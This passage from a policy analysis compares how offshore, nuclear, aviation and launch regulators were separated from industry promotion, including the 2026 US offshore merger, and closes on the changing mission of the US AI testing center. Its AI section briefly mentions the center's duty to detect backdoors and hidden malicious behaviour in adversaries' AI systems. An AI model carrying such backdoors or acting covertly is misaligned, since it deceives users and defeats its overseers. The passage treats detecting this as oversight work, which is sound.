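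The clearest account of what separation itself achieved comes from Walter Cruickshank, who worked for US offshore regulators for more than forty years and served as acting director of BOEM. He told Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, that after the split a safety official automatically attended the regular meetings between bureau heads and the department's political leaders. Before that, offshore safety had mostly come up in those meetings after an accident. This is one person's recollection, but he was in a good position to know. His account is also plausible, because a director in charge of both leasing and safety has to decide which to raise with the leadership, whereas BSEE's director had only safety problems to report.

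### Pressure from above

A seat at those meetings did not protect BSEE from the department's leaders. In 2017 the Trump administration chose Scott Angelle, a Louisiana politician, to run the bureau. He promoted lighter regulation as a way to increase offshore production, and the 2019 revision of the well control rule followed. GAO commended BSEE's management reforms in 2021. In a response quoted in 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*, Angelle mentioned record production and the "billions in annual royalty income" it brought in, both of which were the responsibility of other bureaus.

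While Angelle was director, BSEE wrote many of the procedures that GAO had been requesting. The agency seems to have become better organized, but also more sympathetic to the industry's complaints about its rules. His record shows that an agency without a formal duty to promote drilling can still promote it if the president wants more oil and appoints a director who agrees.

In the fall of 2025, the career official who headed BSEE's Alaska office wrote in a public comment that staff cuts had left the office "below sustainable levels", just as Congress was requiring more lease sales off Alaska. Northey and Stevenson report that the administration put him on leave after the press picked up his comment. BSEE was still a separate bureau then, so he could speak for a safety agency, but its leaders answered to the same Secretary as the people selling the leases.

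### The case for a merger

BSEE and BOEM had never been fully independent of each other. They worked in the same buildings in New Orleans, Alaska and California, applied the same law and dealt with the same companies. The National Academy of Public Administration supported keeping BSEE separate but found that the two bureaus would always need each other, and suggested a formal process for taking their disagreements to senior managers.

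The split divided responsibility for retiring old wells and platforms. When an offshore field runs out, its operator has to plug the wells and remove the equipment. BSEE enforced the deadlines for this work, while BOEM decided how much money companies had to set aside for it. In 2024 GAO found that both bureaus had failed to finish planned improvements, leaving the government exposed to billions of dollars in costs if companies did not pay. BOEM had been working on its part for more than a decade. A single agency might have coordinated the two jobs better, but the problem began when MMS was doing both.

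Erik Milito of the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, made a similar argument about permits. He says in Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior Department to merge offshore oil and gas regulatory agencies* (2026) that two agencies administering one law can produce "inconsistencies and delays". But companies do not seem to have considered this urgent. James Noe, a lawyer who lobbies for the association, told Northey and Stevenson that the industry had not pushed for the merger. He said the idea had been around since 2011, and that the government acted on it partly because it was preparing to license seabed mining.

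President Trump's first Interior Secretary, Ryan Zinke, considered merging the bureaus in 2017, and the department revived the plan on April 3, 2026. Its announcement, *Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration* (2026), promised better coordination and less duplication, and said that all existing protections would remain. Officials also promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" on a web page for the transition, quoted in Bud's Offshore Energy's *update on the transition to the marine minerals administration* (2026). The Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026) that the department expected the change to speed up drilling permits.

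### Objections

Several senators had apparently not heard of the plan to reunite the offshore energy agencies more than a week after it was announced, according to Stevenson (2026) in *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*. Democrats who knew about the plan disliked it, while several Republicans welcomed it as streamlining. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the department, accused Interior Secretary Doug Burgum of breaking the law by not notifying Congress in advance.

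Environmental groups called the merger a return to MMS. The Natural Resources Defense Council says in its press release *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that the government created BOEM and BSEE on the recommendation of an independent commission. In fact, Salazar ordered the split in May 2010, and the National Commission endorsed the idea in its January 2011 report. The commission did study the question at length, however, and its lead investigator called the 2026 plan "exceedingly reckless".

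Juliette Kayyem, who helped direct the government's response to the spill, questioned the goal of efficiency, arguing that safety rules for dangerous industries are supposed to slow things down. An agency that issues permits faster is therefore not necessarily doing better. Her argument applies to delays spent examining a well design, but it is less persuasive when an application is waiting for one bureau to get a file from another.

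The critics' most concrete worry was about staffing. BOEM and BSEE together had about 1,500 full-time employees under President Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, and the administration proposed cutting that to 874. Its 2027 budget request would also cut the bureaus' funding by 42 percent. Over the same period, the merged agency would have to handle more lease sales and a new mining industry.

Burgum told a hearing in May that he wanted "more inspectors". He said he was moving communications, computing and personnel staff into his own office, so some of the missing jobs may still exist elsewhere in the department. But hundreds of employees had left through buyouts and early retirement. Cruickshank thought that the workload would depend on how many companies bid for the new leases and then drilled, and that staff who had worked on offshore wind could move to oil and gas.

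On July 8, four Democrats in Congress asked GAO to investigate. In their letter, published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2026), they asked whether the department had set measurable objectives for the merger and whether the new agency would have enough money and scientific expertise to oversee the industry. They also asked how the agency would protect its decisions, including those on permits, from outside influence. A GAO spokesperson confirmed that the office had received the request and was deciding whether to take it up, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), republished by the Office of Jared Huffman, who signed the letter.

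### Order 3451

Burgum signed the merger order, Order 3451, two days later. It transferred all the staff, powers and duties of BOEM and BSEE to the MMA, whose director reports to the same assistant secretary as the two bureaus did. Existing regulations stayed in force.

In the order, the Department of the Interior argues that the safety reforms made since 2010 are firmly established in regulation, so it can now focus on efficiency. Separate bureaus had required two sets of executives, computer systems and support staff, and had made it harder to move employees to where the department needed them. The order also presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance and critical minerals priorities". The department dismisses the possibility of a conflict between leasing and safety by attributing the Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly to the companies' mistakes.

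The order cites nearly 2,000 active leases and nearly 1,300 structures to show how much work the department has to manage. Of more than 12,000 inspections a year, about 11,980 in 2025 were of oil and gas structures and about 20 were of offshore wind facilities. That is roughly nine inspections for each oil and gas structure, but the count doesn't show how thorough they were, and the order doesn't give the number of inspectors, the length of their visits or the problems they found. It also doesn't estimate what the duplication cost or how much time the merger would save.

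A weakness in the argument that regulations now protect safety is that they need inspectors to enforce them, and the department can rewrite them, as it did with the well control rule in 2019. A separate safety bureau did not prevent that revision, but merging the bureaus removes one obstacle to another, because the official who proposes to adopt or relax a safety rule is now also responsible for leasing.

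The department left revenue collection with ONRR, accepting that it can be worthwhile to separate conflicting tasks, but it disagreed with the critics about which tasks conflict.

### What has happened since

The department chose Matthew Giacona, the head of the leasing bureau (BOEM), to lead the merged agency (the MMA). Cruickshank had earlier praised him and said he had a good reputation among BOEM's staff. Giacona was acting director by July 16, when the MMA proposed to lease more than 31 million acres off American Samoa for seabed mining, according to MarineLink's *US Proposes Seabed Mining Lease of Blocks Off American Samoa* (2026). By November 19 the agency had completed its first sale of seabed mining leases, at 20 cents an acre, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026).

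On August 3, less than four weeks after the merger, the department proposed changes through the new agency to the safety rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The official announcement, reproduced in Oil and Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*, describes the changes as a way to "modernize and refine" the rules while keeping strong oversight. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, describes the proposal as the Trump administration's second attempt to roll back safety requirements in the far north.

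The proposal is hard to reconcile with the promise of no rollbacks, although that promise covered only the transition and a proposed rule changes nothing until the department makes it final. The proposal is not good evidence that the merger weakened safety, because the administration first attempted such a change while BSEE was still a separate bureau.

Much of the merger is still unfinished. The House spending bill for 2027 proposed separate budgets for BOEM and BSEE and did not mention the MMA. When a hurricane threatened the Gulf, the MMA announced its response on the website of BSEE, the old safety bureau, in *MMA Monitors Gulf of America Oil and Gas Activities*.

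The order gives the director until April 10, 2027 to settle the agency's structure, including "clear internal lines of authority for safety and environmental enforcement functions". By July 10, 2027 he must report to the Secretary on what he has done to expand and modernize inspections. Cruickshank believes safety can remain a priority in a combined agency if its managers want it to. They could preserve much of what he valued in the split by giving the head of safety a separate staff and a regular place in the department's meetings. If they instead put inspectors under regional managers who are also responsible for lease sales, the MMA will be organized much as MMS was in 2010.

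## What happened when nuclear, aviation and other offshore regulators were separated from promotion?

The split between offshore leasing and safety lasted less than fifteen years, and a single official's order ended it. Congress made a more durable separation for nuclear power in 1974 by passing a law.

### The US Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that the AEC put weapons and promotion ahead of safety, and that this gradually damaged public confidence in it. They also credit the AEC with twenty years of "conscientious regulation". Both were historians at the agency that replaced it. AEC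 officials knew that one accident could destroy the industry, but they also feared that strict rules would scare off investors. In 1955, commissioner Willard Libby warned that "unnecessary regulation" might end nuclear power before it got started.

A dispute the next year showed how promotion could affect a safety decision. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1, a new type of reactor called a fast breeder, about 30 miles from Detroit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. The AEC withheld the panel's report from its congressional overseers and the governor of Michigan, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a nonprofit. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) adds that the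 AEC's chairman told Congress he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although the agency had not finished its review. The AEC then granted the permit. Years later two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies melted, without releasing any radiation.

The AEC's two-step licensing system let it settle open safety questions during construction, so a conditional permit was not improper in itself. But this case is stronger evidence than anything investigators found about MMS and the Macondo well, because the commissioners who set aside the experts' doubts were also running a program to get private reactors built, and Congress was pressing them for results.

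The AEC tried to separate promotion from regulation internally. In 1961 it gave regulation its own director, and in 1963 it moved the regulators to a different location. The same commissioners still made the final decisions on both.

The AEC's later record was mixed. Nuclear plants warmed rivers more than coal plants did, and critics wanted the AEC to regulate this. The AEC replied that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. But it opposed bills that would have given it the power, unless coal plants faced the same conditions, because it feared nuclear power would become less competitive. In 1971, after emergency cooling systems performed badly in small-scale tests, it issued interim rules before its task force had finished studying the problem. Walker and Wellock think it hurried to avoid licensing delays. That June, however, it proposed targets that would cut permitted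 radioactive releases from plants by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests.

By then the industry was unhappy too. In the 1960s the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, so each employee had about four times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970.

Critics of nuclear power wanted a stricter regulator, while President Nixon, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and presumably speed it up. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) itself had asked for a legal separation that year. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety. The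 Energy Research and Development Administration took over promotion and weapons, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The separation was strong because the NRC had its own five commissioners and a legal duty focused on safety, and no promoter could overrule it. The separation was also written into statute, so undoing it would take another statute. Both the NRC and the Energy Department survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

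Separating nuclear regulation from promotion changed the organization chart more than the safety work. The NRC inherited the AEC's licensing and rulemaking tasks and much of its outlook. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A commission that President Carter appointed faulted the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety. It found that, more than four years after the split, the "old AEC promotional philosophy" persisted in key offices below the top.

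The NRC became stricter after the Three Mile Island accident. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and stopped issuing operating licenses until February 1980. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Separation may have made the pause in licensing easier, because the NRC had no duty to expand the industry. But the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling in 2010 while it was still responsible for selling leases, so a combined agency can also stop work after a disaster.

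Having a single mission did not protect the NRC from pressure in Congress. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it based its rules more on measured risk. In 2000 the NRC replaced its inspection program with one that graded problems by their importance to safety. Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the new program. Pressure from politicians who want lighter regulation can sometimes lead a regulator to fix a real fault.

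### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut its power, and three reactors melted down. As Carrigan recounts, critics blamed collusive ties between power companies, regulators and politicians, and Prime Minister Naoto Kan called for NISA to leave the ministry.

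The Japanese parliament's investigation reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It found that NISA and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power at the plant. NISA did not make the company fix the problem. This is serious evidence of weak oversight, but regulatory capture could explain it as well as a dual mandate could, and both could have affected officials who moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry.

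Japan's government first planned to put a new safety agency under the Environment Ministry. Parliament went further and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012. It sits within the Environment Ministry for administrative purposes, but its five commissioners make safety decisions independently. The prime minister appoints them with parliament's consent. The law also restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, a practice that reorganization alone would not have stopped.

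The new regulator has been much harder to satisfy. It issued stricter standards in July 2013 and required every reactor to meet them before restarting. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster had restarted. In November 2024 the authority rejected a reactor for the first time under the new standards, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. Courts, local governments and the cost of upgrades also kept reactors closed, so the authority's strictness only partly explains the low number. After Fukushima, even NISA would probably have come under pressure to toughen its standards.

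The economy ministry, which promotes nuclear power, later regained some influence, although it and the authority stayed separate. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on how long reactors may operate from the law that the authority administers to one that the ministry administers. Reactors can now run for more than 60 years if they were shut down for some of that time. The authority still checks whether aging reactors are safe, but one of its five commissioners voted against the accompanying safety rules.

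### The international rule on separation

Article 8(2) of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each country to take appropriate steps to ensure "effective separation" between its nuclear regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The convention does not specify how separate the two must be. Countries submit reports and question each other about them at review meetings, but they face no penalty under the convention for falling short.

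Japan was a party to the convention throughout NISA's existence. In 2007 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed Japan's arrangements and judged NISA effectively independent of the office promoting nuclear power in the same ministry, though it suggested making this clearer in law. After the Fukushima accident four years later, few people in Japan would have agreed. Critics can cite the convention as a standard, but its history suggests that outside reviewers can mistake a formal division of duties for independence in practice.

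### The American turn toward weighing benefits

The NRC is still a separate agency, but its instructions have changed. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024 with strong bipartisan support, required a new mission statement. The law, as quoted in an NRC paper, calls for regulation that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The old statement, reproduced in World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, included the phrase "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". The new one, adopted in January 2025, still begins with protecting public health and safety but adds "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

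A duty not to limit an industry unnecessarily requires a regulator to weigh costs, but that is not a dual mandate. "Enabling deployment" is closer to promotion, because a regulator with that duty could appear to have failed if nobody built a reactor that year.

President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he began with the national importance of abundant energy and accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against the most remote risks. The order gave the commission 18 months to rewrite its rules and set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the aims included balancing safety concerns against economic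 and security benefits and supporting the domestic nuclear industry, which is a promotional task even when assigned to a safety agency.

The president also tightened his control over the commission. An earlier order gave the White House power to review the rules of independent agencies, including the NRC. In June 2025 he fired commissioner Christopher Hanson. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission makes such dismissals much harder to challenge.

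The results so far include faster reviews. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. Longstreth and colleagues, whose organization supports energy innovation, also report that reviews of requests to raise the output of existing reactors now take about half as long. Some of the speedup came from harmless changes, such as better computer models and applications that avoid repeating the same analysis. Rita Baranwal, the chief nuclear officer of the reactor company Radiant, said that dealing with the NRC now felt like "a partnership". Her description could fit either a competent regulator or one that has become too close to its applicants.

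The fixed deadlines are a concern for the reason Holmstrom and Milgrom gave. Anyone can check how many months a license took, but it may take decades to learn whether a reviewer missed something. Longstreth and colleagues warn against arbitrary timelines and argue that meeting deadlines depends mainly on having enough staff. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the NRC's staff had shrunk by about 500 in the two years to June 2026. Most of those who left had retired voluntarily. The ADVANCE Act had given the agency new powers to hire quickly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used only the power to award bonuses, which it gave to 18 people.

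The most disputed proposal concerns radiation. Power plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material must keep exposure below fixed dose limits and, under those limits, "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing the second requirement with defined steps that become stricter as doses approach the limit. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the change only removes ambiguity and that the limits stay the same, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026). The NRC says the limits are well below doses associated with health effects.

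Nieh's assurance looks incomplete. Two senior Democrats on the committees that fund the NRC, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, noted in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) that the proposal would let employers average a worker's dose over several years and, in some circumstances, let companies request higher limits for the public. The regulator's proposal also goes further than the industry's main lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had asked. The institute had supported keeping the existing principle for operating plants and dropping it only for new ones.

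Murray and Kaptur counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision and asked whether anyone had studied the changes' combined effect on safety. A change that is reasonable by itself might still remove a check that another change relies on.

The commission has also limited outside challenges. A rule announced in November 2026 confines the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel or especially important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman welcomed the rule, and Longstreth and colleagues had recommended something similar. The committee would still review a new design like Fermi 1. Another rule, which Newsroom America listed in October, is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

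A recent rule partly reconnects nuclear promotion and regulation, which the old AEC combined. The NRC now allows a company to cite an earlier authorization by the Energy Department or the military as evidence that a reactor's safety features work. The executive order called for the NRC to review only new risks, not those the authorizing department had already addressed. The rule is less permissive, since applicants must show how the earlier authorization meets the NRC's requirements and account for any changes in the design or site. But the Energy Department promotes nuclear power, and its judgment can now support a safety finding by the agency that Congress separated from it.

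Nieh rejects the idea that the NRC has lost its autonomy. He defended its independence at an energy conference in June, while arguing that soaring demand for power required faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). No accident or rise in radiation doses has yet shown him to be wrong, but the changes are too recent for that to mean much. The pressure on the regulator has already shifted from tightening rules to loosening them. In 1971 public worry led an agency with a duty to promote nuclear power to tighten radiation rules, whereas in 2026 a separate safety agency proposed to loosen them under a president who wanted more reactors.

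### The Federal Aviation Administration

Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958 and told it to keep flying safe and to promote civil aviation. The agency kept both duties until a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades on May 11, 1996, killing all 110 people on board. A contractor had improperly packed oxygen generators, which started a fire in the cargo hold.

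The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, partly blamed the FAA. After a cargo fire in 1988, the board had recommended smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds, but the FAA declined to require them because it thought the cost outweighed the benefit. The FAA had also supervised the fast-growing airline poorly. A wish to help a new low-cost carrier succeed may have influenced the FAA, but a regulator with no promotional duty could have made the same mistake about cost.

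Congress removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's main statutory duties that October and made safety its highest priority. The reform was weak, because no office moved and the same administrator remained in charge of everything. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to address a public perception of conflict between promotion and safety, and did not intend to change the FAA's organization or functions. Another section of the law still requires the administrator to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

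Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about the software, and that FAA managers had sometimes sided with the company against their own technical experts. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the plane, but it let the plane keep flying until after the second crash.

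Congress had not separated promotion from oversight at the FAA, so these failures do not prove that separation does not work. They do show that deleting a duty from a statute may leave an agency's habits intact. Delegation was a more direct cause of the FAA's failures than any remaining duty to promote aviation. Congress had encouraged delegation for years, including in a law passed in the same month as the first crash. The FAA also had too few specialists to do all the work itself, much as MMS lacked engineers who understood deepwater wells.

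The wider safety record suggests the opposite. From February 2009 until a midair collision over Washington in January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Better equipment, better training and shared data on near misses explain much of this improvement, and airlines had their own strong reasons to avoid crashes. Neither the long safe period nor the 737 MAX crashes are strong evidence of the effect of the few words Congress deleted in 1996.

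### A launch office that must still promote

The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation, by contrast, has an explicit dual mandate. It licenses private rocket launches and protects the public from them. The law also directs the Secretary of Transportation, who has assigned the work to the FAA, to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches.

GAO found no evidence in 2006 that promotion had compromised the FAA office's safety work, but warned that conflicts could arise as the industry grew. In 2014, a test flight of SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane built to carry tourists, broke up over California and killed a pilot. The immediate cause was that he unlocked part of the tail too early. The safety board found that the company had not guarded against such a mistake. It also found that the FAA office had waived some requirements for analyzing human error without checking whether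 the company's substitutes were adequate. FAA staff told investigators that managers had felt pressure to approve permits on time and had held back some technical questions to reduce the burden on the company.

Critics of dual mandates expect this kind of behavior. But a 120-day statutory deadline could have caused it even without a duty to promote, and the office's main legal task was to protect people on the ground. Congress had largely barred the FAA from writing rules to protect people on board, and has extended that ban until 2028. The office has a good record on its main task, as no licensed launch has killed a member of the public. Launching over the sea or empty land helps keep that risk low.

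### Britain after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea. The fires killed 167 people. Workers on the night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance.

The Department of Energy was responsible for both oil production and safety on platforms. In 1980 a government committee had recommended keeping safety in the department, over the objections of the committee's trade union members. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, found that the department's inspections of the platform had been "superficial to the point of being of little use". An inspector had visited the month before the disaster and missed the defects in the system for handing over maintenance work.

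Cullen's 1990 report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. In April 1991 it moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which already oversaw hazards in factories and chemical plants. This was a strong separation because promotion and safety now belonged to different ministers, and only the prime minister was above both.

The method of regulation changed as well. Cullen wanted each operator to submit a "safety case", a document that identifies the main hazards on an installation and shows how the company controls them. The regulator must accept it before the installation can operate. CSIS, a Washington research institute, wrote in 2010 that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the company and makes up for some of the regulator's lack of knowledge. It said American regulators worried more about efficiency and quick approvals.

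Britain has not had another disaster like Piper Alpha, but no one can tell how much of this is due to the new regulator, the new method or companies being more careful after the fire. The separation has survived a renewed push for production. In 2015 the government created a body, now called the North Sea Transition Authority, to get as much economic value as possible from the remaining oil and gas, but did not make it responsible for workers' safety.

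### Norway's split without a disaster

Norway split its offshore regulator in a calmer period. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate had managed oil resources and overseen safety since the 1970s, and it kept both jobs even after a floating accommodation platform, the Alexander L. Kielland, capsized in 1980, killing 123 people. On January 1, 2004, as part of a wider reform of government inspectorates, its safety staff became a separate agency, the Petroleum Safety Authority.

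The 2004 reform was a smaller change than it appears, because the old directorate already had an unusual form of separation. Its resource managers answered to the petroleum ministry and its safety staff to a ministry responsible for labor, so a dispute could reach two ministers even though one director ran the agency. The reform removed the shared director.

Eleven months later, gas escaped from a well beneath the Snorre A platform and surrounded it. The crew regained control before the gas could ignite, and the new authority called it one of the most serious incidents ever in Norwegian waters. Most of the causes were in the company's planning, so the accident's timing is not evidence against the split. In 2019 Norway's auditor general criticized the authority for being too slow to use its stronger powers when companies failed to correct problems. Like BSEE in the United States, the authority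 found it difficult to be firm even though it had no drilling to promote.

Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen (2015) suggest a reason why this difficulty persists in *Regulation under Uncertainty*. Offshore projects involve many independent firms, which can together create a hidden hazard unintentionally. Neither the firms nor the regulator can estimate the probability of a danger they have not imagined. A regulator therefore needs close contact with the industry to learn about new hazards, but that contact can make it reluctant to punish companies.

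### What comparisons of offshore safety can settle

*Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* (Bennear, 2015) compared the rules in the United States, Britain and Norway. All three countries were moving toward a similar mix of strict liability for damage, detailed technical requirements, and "management-based" rules that make companies analyze and control their own hazards. Accidents largely determined when each country adopted each part.

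Theory supports management-based regulation, the European method, but Bennear found little data on whether it works better than detailed requirements, and what she found cast doubt on it. European offshore workers had a much lower death rate before Deepwater Horizon, which is consistent with a benefit from separation, but unions, weather, the age of platforms and the way governments count injuries also differ.

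The European Union nevertheless adopted separation in a 2013 directive, a response to Deepwater Horizon, which requires member states to keep offshore safety oversight independent of licensing and revenue collection. Countries with fewer than six normally staffed installations may opt out of the full separation, because a small country may have too few experts for two agencies. In *Designing Regulatory Governance Models for Managing Hydrocarbon Resources*, Pereira, Wifa and Moses look to Norway and Britain for lessons for emerging producers in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia, where a shortage of experts could matter a good deal.

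### How the cases compare

| Case | Lowest authority over both tasks before | Lowest authority over both tasks after | Reason for the change | Later difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, 1975 | AEC commissioners | President | Distrust of the AEC and slow licensing | Three Mile Island, 1979; pressure to promote from 2025 |
| British offshore, 1991 | Energy secretary | Prime minister | Piper Alpha | No comparable disaster |
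| US aviation, 1996 | FAA administrator | FAA administrator | ValuJet crash | 737 MAX crashes |
| US space launches | FAA launch office | No change | None | SpaceShipTwo, 2014 |
| Norwegian offshore, 2004 | Head of the directorate | Prime minister | Reform of inspectorates | Slow use of stronger powers |
| US offshore, 2011 | Head of MMS's offshore division | Assistant secretary | Deepwater Horizon | Merger in 2026 |
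| Japanese nuclear power, 2012 | Economy minister | Prime minister | Fukushima | Loss of control over reactor lifetimes, 2023 |

The four separations that left only a president or prime minister above both promotion and safety have lasted. The American offshore split, which left both bureaus under one assistant secretary and was not required by law, is the only one of these separations that a government has reversed. These are only a few well-known cases, but the pattern makes sense because a minister can merge two bureaus more easily than a government can take an agency away from another ministry or repeal a law.

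The evidence that separation makes an industry safer is much weaker. Most of these governments acted after a disaster, when they would probably have tightened the rules anyway. The NRC is the best test of separation alone because it was created before the worst American reactor accident. It changed little until that accident happened. Norway also acted without a recent disaster, but its safety staff already reported to a different minister.

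Separation also did not determine how much politicians cared about safety. They could still weaken a separate regulator by changing its mission, replacing its leaders, setting deadlines or moving a decision to another ministry, as happened to varying degrees in the United States and Japan. Separation did make some of these moves more visible. A president who wants the NRC to support the nuclear industry has to issue a public order, while the AEC's chairman could show support simply by accepting an invitation to a groundbreaking.

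## How has the US AI testing center's mission changed, and how independent is it?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the mission of the US government's AI testing center in June 2025 with a press release. No law sets out what the center must do, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, so the Commerce Department can rewrite its duties. Changing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mission, by contrast, took an act of Congress.

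### Three names and two missions

The center began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) reports that the Commerce Department created it to support tasks from an executive order that President Biden had signed the month before. In May 2024 the institute published a strategy based on two principles, which NIST stated as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". Its work covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

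Even then the institute had some interest in helping companies. NIST expected the strategy to "facilitate safe and responsible AI innovation". The institute also talked with allied governments about a level playing field for firms that operate globally, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. But in its principles, the institute put safety first and treated the benefits of AI as depending on it.

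In 2025, Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and presented the change as a break with the past. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, although the institute had worked through voluntary agreements and could not limit anyone. He made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research, and gave it six duties. The word "safety" does not appear in any of them, though several deal with dangers as security matters.

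| Role or duty since June 2025 | Kind of task | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as industry's main contact for testing and research | Mixed | It brings in models to test, but it also makes companies the center's clients |
| Develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards | Mostly safety oversight | Companies may ignore the guidelines |
| Make voluntary agreements and test for risks to national security | Safety oversight | The tests look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons |
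| Compare US systems with adversaries' and track foreign adoption and competition | Mostly promotion | The results show how US firms are doing against their rivals |
| Look for vulnerabilities and hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems | Mixed | Warnings protect users and also steer them toward US products |
| Coordinate testing methods with other agencies | Safety oversight | It helps agencies share expertise |
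| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and seek US dominance in standards | Promotion | US firms benefit directly |

Some of these labels are debatable. Comparing American and Chinese models is also useful for safety, because it helps officials estimate when a dangerous ability will reach models that anyone can download. The duty to look for backdoors and covert behavior is harder to defend as pure safety work, since it applies only to adversaries' systems. The center can look for the same faults in American models under its national security duty, but its mission doesn't specifically require this.

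The center almost certainly took its latest name, CAISSI, between September 29 and November 8, 2026. On September 29 President Trump told technology executives that the government would be "officially renaming" artificial intelligence, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) refers to an executive order on the subject that month. By November 8 an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), was using the new name and noted that the center had gone by its old one "until recently". The change was part of a switch across the federal government that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

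The mission barely changed with the new name. NIST's current text repeats the 2025 duties nearly word for word, except that it replaces "AI" with "SI" and, in two places, refers to "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. So the real change of mission happened in June 2025.

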